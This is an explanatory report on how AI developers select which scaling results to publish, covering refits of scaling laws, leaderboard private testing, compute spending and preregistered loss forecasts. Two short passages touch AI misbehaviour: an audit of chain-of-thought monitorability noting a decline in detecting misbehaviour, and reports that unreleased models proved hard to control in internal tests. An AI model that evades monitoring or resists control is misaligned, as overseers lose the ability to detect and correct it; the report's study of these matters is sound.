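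Several of these choices moved the result towards DeepMind's published law. When the researchers started their fit to the recovered Chinchilla points at DeepMind's published values, they got almost exactly DeepMind's law, even though a wider search found a better fit. With their own models, adding results from partway through training tended to bring the law closer to DeepMind's. So did using a particular learning rate for every model, although a different rate gave a smaller fitting error.

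A researcher who expects to find 20 tokens per parameter could therefore keep adjusting the analysis until that number appears. This would be a form of publication bias that favours agreement with earlier work, whether or not that work was optimistic. Li and colleagues did not show that anyone had done this. But when a paper reports neither its fitting method nor its data, readers cannot tell a real confirmation from one produced this way, so they should be cautious about counting it as independent support. Li and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers covering the number of models, their size range, the choice of hyperparameters and the details of the fit.

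### How often test scores follow a smooth trend

Most of these checks concern loss, but companies usually advertise downstream results, which are less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined another research group's published results for 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its score changed linearly with a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met that standard.

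They sorted the other 28 into five groups by the shape of the curve. On some tasks, scores fell as the models improved at predicting text. On others, scores changed direction, varied too much to forecast, or showed no trend. The last group contained "breakthrough" tasks, where scores stayed low and then rose steeply. These tasks do benefit from scale, so the 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks on which a forecaster could have extended a simple line from smaller models, not the share on which larger models do better.

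The same task can also look predictable in one study and irregular in another. Lourie and colleagues compared the 46-task results with those from a second group's models, which ranged from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The two studies shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in model design and question format, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues excluded one task because the testing software marked wrong answers as correct.

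The text used to measure loss can change which training dataset looks better. Lourie and colleagues used a conversational question-answering test called CoQA to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. A company could therefore favour its own dataset through its choice of text, even if it reported every training run.

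The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and one set of models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they used may share unknown biases. They also suggest that better methods could make downstream scores more predictable. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, they wrote that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. They also described evidence that pretraining loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stay the same. That condition is hard to meet when comparing models from different companies, or one company's models from different years.

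Readers can use these results as a rough test for selective reporting. If a company picked five of the 46 tasks at random, there would be about a 0.6 per cent chance that all five were predictable. If its report shows five smooth curves and no irregular ones, the company therefore probably selected the tasks, unless it has found much better measures. The selection may be reasonable, since noisy tests are unreliable, but the five curves are not evidence that most abilities can be forecast.

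### Runs missing from the data

A refit uses only the points a developer has published, so it can confirm a law that omissions have distorted, as in the earlier example of a hidden plateau. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues reported training more than 400 models and, according to Li and colleagues, said that the chart included every model trained for the paper. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 dots, leaving at least 155 models unaccounted for. Some dots may be hidden beneath others or have been missed in the extraction, and DeepMind may have used all the models in its own fit. Outsiders know about the gap only because DeepMind gave a total, and they cannot tell from the paper whether the missing models did better or worse than the rest.

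DeepMind left the five outliers in the chart despite their conspicuously high losses, which is weak evidence that it did not simply remove bad results. Gao's work on selective disclosure is a reason for caution, since a sender who wants a dataset to look complete may deliberately keep some unfavourable points.

The number of known errors in developers' papers is also a poor basis for comparing them. Outsiders found DeepMind's mistake because its paper described the method and included a chart from which they could extract the data. If DeepMind had published the same chart as an ordinary image, outsiders would have had to trace the dots by hand, much less precisely. A company that publishes only a finished curve gives critics almost nothing to correct, and its record may look cleaner than DeepMind's for that reason alone.

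Training new models is a stronger check because it does not depend on the developer's choice of data. Porian and colleagues corrected OpenAI's method and used it to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget. Their prediction was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size, which is good evidence that DeepMind's main finding did not depend on leaving out unfavourable small runs. It is much weaker evidence about large runs, because their largest run used about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. A plateau that began above that scale would not have appeared in their results.

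## What developers choose to show and what staff say is held back

Outsiders learn about the largest training runs from the documents that developers publish and from what employees tell journalists. Both sources are partial, since companies decide what goes into their documents and employees who talk to the press often have a grievance.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described two forecasts it had made before it knew the outcomes, including one of the model's loss. OpenAI measured this loss on internal code that was not in the training data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement, even on a smaller model. The company published the formula for the curve it used to forecast the loss, but not the fitted values.

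OpenAI also scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's training budget equals 1. This hides the amount of compute, but readers can still estimate the exponent from the plotted points, because dividing every budget by the same number leaves the exponent unchanged. They can also see how close the forecast came. The size of the budget would help a competitor more than someone checking the scaling law, so OpenAI's stated commercial motive explains the omission better than a wish to make the curve look good.

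The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The average is over problems, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute budget and 2 for one with a thousandth. It halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, so it should fall to about 0.71 at the full budget. These values correspond to typical (geometric mean) pass rates of 2 and 14 per cent for the two small models and a forecast of 49 per cent for the large one.

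OpenAI's forecasting method uses the logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method cannot use a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This is a good technical reason to exclude the hardest problems, but it limits what the successful forecast proves. Much smaller models could already solve the remaining problems occasionally, so the forecast did not test whether anyone can predict when a larger model will first solve a problem that all smaller ones fail.

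OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty but charted results only for the third-easiest. GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI did not say by how much, so readers cannot tell whether the miss was trivial.

The report contains other bad news. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, where the older GPT-3.5 had scored 36. It ranked in the bottom 5 per cent on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI also disclosed that part of one test, BIG-bench, had leaked into the training data, and left out GPT-4's results on that test. OpenAI was more selective about tasks on which models get worse as they grow, several of which a public competition had collected. It wrote that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and charted one task where it did.

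OpenAI seems more likely to have withheld details from its GPT-4 technical report to protect its methods than to hide a failed forecast. The company wrote that it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before training later large models, but its announcement of the o1 model eighteen months later contains no such forecast.

### A compute axis without numbers

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Two charts plot its accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, against compute. Accuracy climbs steadily with both the compute used in training and the compute used to answer. The compute axes are logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) pointed out that they have no numbers.

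Without numbers on the compute axis, the slope means very little. Suppose the points on such a chart rise by 40 percentage points from left to right. The chart would look the same whatever range of compute the axis covered, but another 10 points would take 1.8 times as much compute if the range were tenfold, 5.6 times if it were thousandfold, and 32 times if it were millionfold.

It is unclear whether the training axis covers all of o1's training or only the reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argued that it covers only the reinforcement learning. If it covered all training, the low-scoring points would be versions of o1 that had barely begun pretraining, which OpenAI would have had little reason to produce.

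The charts suggest that more reinforcement learning and longer answers both helped on this exam, and that accuracy was still rising at the right-hand edge. Readers can't tell from them how many runs OpenAI made, whether it left out any points, or whether other exams would have produced equally smooth lines. OpenAI said it chose this exam because recent models scored so well on two older mathematics tests that those tests no longer distinguished between them.

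Forethought objected that a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis makes progress look better than it is, since each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. It also compared o1 with brute force, using a 2024 study, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their results also looked nearly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent, so the shape of OpenAI's line does not show that o1 was more efficient than brute force. Forethought guessed that it was, because otherwise o1 would not have taken so long to develop, but found little evidence for this in the chart.

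OpenAI did publish some figures showing how o1's scores improve with more sampling. With a single answer per question, o1 scored 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and using a scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent. Readers can therefore roughly estimate how much extra computation those gains required, although sampling more answers is not the same as giving the model longer to think. OpenAI also reported that a version of o1 scored 213 points in a programming contest by choosing carefully which solutions to submit, compared with the 156 it would have scored by choosing at random.

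A chart can have numbers on its axis and still not allow a fair comparison. OpenAI's next model, o3, did far better than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The chart gave the cost per task, but nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Forethought calculated that the most expensive version of o3, at about $3,000 a task, used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Forethought wanted developers to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute, and to include results for brute force and for people. It added that a developer who does neither may not want readers to know how well its models scale.

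That suspicion is reasonable but unproved. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users. The same motive could explain the blank axis, since competitors could have used the numbers to judge how much reinforcement learning to pay for. A company could have published this chart whether its curve was steep or disappointing.

### Reinforcement-learning curves that level off

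A year later, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, published much of what the o1 chart lacks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they measured compute in GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran) and reported a total of more than 400,000. They fitted each curve with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

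R is the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solves after training with compute C. R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. The model reaches 0.40 at C_mid, 0.56 with ten times that compute and 0.60 with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 percentage points and the second only about 3. Around C_mid the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, so if a developer published only that stretch, readers would see no sign of the ceiling.

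Khatri and colleagues first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and disclosed that some choices made training unstable beyond that point. They then removed one component at a time from their combined method in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting each curve to the first half of the run and checking it against the second. Finally, they did a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, whose estimated ceiling barely depended on how much of the run they fitted.

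The ceilings varied with the method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better on a small compute budget did worse on a large one. Khatri and colleagues also trained models with recipes published by other developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, and all of these levelled off below the model trained with the team's own recipe.

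In this paper, people working at a large AI company publicly reported plateaus, so companies do not suppress every such result. But most of the disappointing curves came from competitors' recipes or from options that the researchers had rejected, and the paper offered a method that did better, which makes a plateau easier to publish. The main experiments also used a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a flagship product. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship of that year, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI policy and research.

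Khatri and colleagues had a large compute budget by public standards. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model. However, Khatri and colleagues noted that OpenAI had increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The study's curves cannot show where the largest developers' own methods level off.

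### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as in 2024, and the researchers had made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre that helps run the project, reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own account of what they disclose, compared with 74 per cent in 2024.

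| Company | Compute | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 50% | 20% |
| Meta | 22% | 50% | 20% |
| Google | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 40% | 32% |

The most relevant of the nine compute indicators covers the total compute used to build a model, including experiments. Comparing this total with the figure for the final run would show how much training the public does not see. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the total, and both also disclosed costs. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for hyperparameter searches. Writer reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. These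 are small models, and the two companies divided their budgets so differently that neither is a good guide to spending at OpenAI or Google.

Wan and colleagues observed that the companies whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the most capable systems were the least transparent. Anthropic has since given a rough upper limit for the training compute of most of its 2026 models, and OpenAI has released some loss measurements, so the zeros in the table are partly out of date.

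Companies were more willing to publish test scores than risks. Twelve of the 13 companies released results on their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues attributed this to the marketing value of good scores and to the fear that reporting risks would lead to lawsuits. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four, so the explanation fits them less well. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although overlap can make a model's scores misleadingly high.

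Wan and colleagues thought that copyright lawsuits discouraged openness about data and that competition discouraged openness about compute. They also pointed out that these pressures cannot explain why IBM was more open than companies that disclosed nothing about either. Management's preferences must matter too.

A poor score does not show that a company has hidden bad results. *Silent Updates*, a 2026 scorecard of how companies disclose changes to models already in use, treats a low score as missing public evidence, not as a sign of misconduct. A high score does not rule out selective reporting either, because the Index records whether a company published a result, not whether the result was typical. A developer could satisfy every indicator for capability tests and still report only its best run.

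### Blocked papers at Google DeepMind

The most direct evidence that a laboratory has held back unflattering research is an April 2025 Financial Times article about Google DeepMind, based on interviews with current and former staff. Sherwood News, The Next Web and other outlets repeated its claims, but they relied on the same interviews, so the reports together count as one piece of evidence.

The new rules affected at least two kinds of work. According to Fortune (2026), the six-month embargo covered strategically sensitive papers on generative AI and was meant to stop competitors from benefiting. Such an embargo delays news of DeepMind's advances, so its published methods lag behind the ones it uses. Blocking a paper in which Google's models do badly has the opposite effect, making its products look better than they are.

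The article cannot establish how often any of this happens, because witnesses remember the blocked papers but seldom know how many were proposed. Suppose managers blocked four unflattering papers in a year. That would mean 90 per cent got through if staff had proposed forty, but only 20 per cent if they had proposed five. Outsiders who don't know which papers managers blocked also cannot check their quality, and some might have failed an ordinary scientific review.

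Counting blocked papers could also understate the problem. Franco and colleagues traced a set of survey experiments and found that most researchers with null results never wrote them up, often because they expected rejection. Scientists who expect managers to refuse a paper may also decide not to write it, and a count of blocked papers would miss these cases.

Strict review may make it harder for the company to keep researchers. In the same article, Fortune reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where researchers work, on the staff DeepMind had lost to competitors. A quarter of those who had left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The only evidence for this is that the departures coincided with the tighter rules, and there were other reasons to leave.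 Earlier that month, Fortune had described stalled models at DeepMind and judged that Google was no longer competitive with the best American developers.

That earlier article is more relevant to scaling than the accounts of blocked papers, and it shows that news of trouble can reach the public without the company's help. It is still hard to interpret, because models can stall or be delayed for reasons unrelated to scaling. Despite the difficulties, Google released Gemini 4 later in the year.

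### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), an economics researcher named Tom Cunningham left in September and complained in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Other anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI favored positive findings, such as an estimate that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day, over research on job losses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* added that the company's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, whose background is in political damage control.

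OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its chief economist in 2024. Such an expansion would not rule out selective publication. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but must also "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. Staff could read this as a call to fix problems as well as describe them, or as a warning to be careful about what they describe.

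Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, made a milder complaint under his own name when he left OpenAI in October 2024, writing that the company's high profile had made it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) described an earlier dispute in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to a board member's paper that implicitly criticised the company.

These accounts support each other because they come from different people at different times, and two of the witnesses are named. They make it likely that OpenAI considers its reputation when deciding what to publish about policy and economics. They are much weaker evidence about scaling research. None of the witnesses described a suppressed training result, and a loss curve that departs from its expected trend does not create the political problem for an AI company that a forecast of mass unemployment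 does.

There is also evidence that laboratories do not always withhold bad news. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The disclosures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came with reports of a notable decline in this monitorability. Google DeepMind published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also reported scores but defined the measures differently, which makes the companies hard to compare. Two of the paper's authors assigned the audit's scores, and they recommended repeating the audit with access to more than public documents.

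Whether a result counts as bad news depends on the company. eWeek contrasted OpenAI's caution with the frequent warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate large numbers of office jobs. A White House adviser accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. If that accusation has any merit, a company may publish an alarming forecast out of self-interest, just as it may withhold one.

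### Models stronger than the public ones

The largest recent body of testimony concerns successes that companies have held back. In November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

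In the replies that Axios printed, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous claims about powerful secret models deserve some suspicion because they help a company's image, even when the speaker means them as a warning, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading only days earlier. But part of the claim has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the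 model that found it, but they can't check an internal loss figure that way.

A company that fears misuse or loss of control withholds its strongest models, rather than the weak ones it would withhold to protect its reputation. The public models at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 are therefore weaker than what the companies can build, and an outsider would be wrong to assume that every unreleased model was a failure.

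The strong models do not show whether loss is still falling with compute at the old rate. Mills described reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the rapid improvement, but gave no figures for the models' loss or compute. A laboratory could get much better results from reinforcement learning even if its pretraining runs fell short of their forecasts. The proofs are also selected successes, since outsiders do not know how many problems the same models failed to solve. A laboratory with an excellent hidden model could also have trained a disappointing one a few months earlier, and employees alarmed by the excellent model would have little reason to mention the disappointing one.

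## Records that show failed and unpublished runs

Outsiders can occasionally count the attempts behind a published AI result, or at least estimate the work they took. The best count comes from a public leaderboard, where researchers found dozens of model variants that companies had tested but never announced.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

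*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers entered many unreleased model variants on a leaderboard site under aliases, learned how voters rated them, and made only the preferred version public. The study sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and traced the private variants to their owners. Meta had 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 over the whole period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. The true numbers may be higher, because the sample did not cover every leaderboard on the site.

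LMArena disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion* but not its count of 27. The abstract of the conference version keeps the figure but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants but not see their scores, so they used a simulation and a small experiment to estimate how much a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best.

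### How much the best variant gains

Singh and colleagues simulated contests for variants with an average true score of 1,200, estimated each variant's score from the outcomes and recorded the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, put the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

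The estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of variation between scores. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gain from picking the best variant is a fixed number of standard deviations for a given number of variants: 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. Dividing each claimed gain by the matching number gives the standard deviation needed to produce that gain.

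| Source of the estimate | Variants tested | Gain in points | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

LMArena simulated identical models, so their scores varied only through luck in the voting. Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in quality, as variants often do when a developer tries several versions of the last stages of training. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected to combining luck with differences in quality. It argued that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model, but this seems to concern an earlier version, since the paper describes estimating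 the scores with that model.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95 per cent margins, two copies of one model would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so LMArena was right to call the gap ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from noise. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high until new votes corrected it.

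The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

New votes correct a lucky score only if the leaderboard lists the model that the public receives. Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said it would add the version that Meta had released. More votes for the customised model would have made its score more precise without measuring the version that users could download.

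In a reply that Willison quoted, LMArena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that companies can't report their highest test score. But a company can still select its best result by waiting for the scores and then releasing that variant. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that under a policy published in March 2024, any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew private testing was available.

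Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to a few private tests at once, such as three. LMArena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Readers would at least know from that label that the published model was one of more than ten, which is the kind of information most scaling papers omit.

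The episode concerns leaderboard scores, not scaling curves. An Arena score measures what voters like, and a developer can make many variants with little compute by changing the later stages of training, so all 27 of Meta's could have come from one or two pretraining runs. The count is not evidence that Meta hid a run whose loss missed its forecast. It does show that a large developer will make dozens of attempts and announce very few of them when each takes little compute and nobody requires a full account. Small scaling experiments also take little compute, though they bring a company much less publicity than a high leaderboard rank.

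### How much computing goes into experiments

Financial records also give some evidence of unpublished work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

The total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. A three-year schedule would raise the total from $5 billion to $6 billion and lower the share spent on final runs to about 8 per cent.

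Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, and the three high ones give $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion total, so it is much more certain that most of the money went elsewhere than exactly what percentage did.

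When the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed how much they had spent on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
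| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, although that is too low because the spending total still includes research on them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its real share is probably a little lower than the table shows. The final pretraining run for IBM's Granite model accounted for a fifth of the cost, according to IBM's breakdown, which is in the same range.

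These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer arithmetic operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu explain that chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs crash and while engineers look for bugs. If final runs took 10 per cent of the money and used the chips twice as efficiently as experiments, they would account for about 18 per cent of the operations.

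Neither figure measures failures, because the remaining spending covers small scaling experiments, tests of new ideas, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Many of these succeed, and a successful test may be why a final run went well. The totals also don't show how many experiments there were. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion could have paid for nine more sets of final runs like the ones it released, or for 45,000 experiments at $100,000 each. The accounts are consistent with both possibilities, which would lead an outsider worried about an abandoned giant model to very different conclusions.

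The estimates establish that a company's released models are a small part of its experimental work, so the company has many results to choose from when deciding what to report. The budget could also cover a secret full-size run, and outsiders cannot use the spending figures to rule one out.

### A complete logbook from Meta

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company also released all its notes on the model's development, including the full logbook of day-to-day training.

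Training took about two months on 992 graphics processors. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, or nearly two a day in total. After each failure, engineers or software removed faulty machines and resumed training from a saved checkpoint. Training was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the total time.

Some of the trouble came from the training itself. At times the loss diverged, meaning it rose and did not recover without intervention. This tended to coincide with a collapse in the loss scalar, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero in low-precision arithmetic.

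The logbook gives an idea of what a company's internal list of runs might look like. It records more than a hundred interruptions to a single training run, most of them unrelated to whether larger models perform better. If a developer disclosed that a hundred jobs had stopped early, outsiders would be wrong to count them as a hundred failed tests of a scaling law.

Divergences are more relevant, because engineers must choose how far back to restart and whether to change the settings. A chart that joins the surviving stretches of training can look like one undisturbed run. Readers who see only that chart would not know how much intervention the result required, or that another team using the same design might have lost its run. Meta also showed by publishing the log that a large company can disclose such difficulties, at least for a model it was offering to researchers and not selling.

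### Marin's public forecasts

The Marin project publishes a forecast of the loss before a large run. David Hall and Percy Liang founded the project at Stanford University in 2024, and Open Athena, a non-profit organisation, now employs its full-time engineers. The team posts its plans, code and data recipes on the software site GitHub and streams measurements from its large runs live. This works like a medical trial register, except that the project maintains the register itself.

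Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many of the smaller experiments, and sixteen entries state a conclusion. In four, all on the choice or formatting of training text, the team found no major improvement or difference. In a fifth, it decided that a well-known method for transferring settings from small models to large ones was "not worth it" compared with the team's own simpler rule. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results, and one-line conclusions like these take less work to write than a paper. However, the list is incomplete and curated by hand, and many entries link to data without stating a conclusion.

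Marin has openly described a large run that went badly. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalled that the team started training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 with hastily chosen settings, on chips that other users could reclaim at any time. When the loss began to spike, the team changed the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each word to earlier ones, and moved the job to more stable hardware. Hall wrote that the model "somehow limped across the finish line" and turned out to be pretty good.

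Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes changes of this kind as Marin's normal practice at the time, which was to start with a solid recipe, measure everything and adapt during training. A company that published only the finished model's test scores would have hidden these changes without saying anything false. Someone using those scores to judge whether the original recipe worked at that size would have reached the wrong conclusion.

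The project's latest large model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes faults that the team found while preparing for the run. In about one run in ten, an error in a calculation divided among several chips caused a set of values in the last layer to collapse at roughly one step in 10,000.

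Another fault did not show up at the planned settings. The team had applied a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, to the layer that turns tokens into numbers. At that layer's normal learning rate, the largest update the optimizer called for was about 6 times the median size. Raising the rate by a fifth increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by two-fifths, to about 700 times. The team went back to an older method for that layer.

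Most of these small failures are poor evidence about scaling because they came from bugs and unsuitable settings that the team then fixed. A developer could fairly leave them out of a fitted curve. A long list of unpublished runs may therefore contain no bad news about larger models.

### How good were the forecasts?

Marin's forecasts have been accurate so far. The largest model in its Delphi series had 25 billion parameters and used about 10^23 operations. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model's documentation, reports that the team predicted its loss to within 0.2 per cent from experiments using 1/300 of the compute. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that a later model with 129 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than its registered forecast of 2.252. Dial adds that this model and another, Snowball, which used slightly more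 compute, both finished within 1 per cent of their loss targets without any spikes.

An error of 1 per cent in the loss can correspond to a larger error in compute. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.8. A model with a loss of 2.252 is 0.452 above that minimum, and 1 per cent of its loss is about 5 per cent of that gap. If the scaling exponent is 0.15, reducing the gap by 5 per cent takes about 40 per cent more compute. Under the same assumptions, an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss corresponds to about 7 per cent more compute. Even the 40 per cent error is small compared with the uncertainty that Mlodozeniec and Frei found in long extrapolations, where equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 or more.

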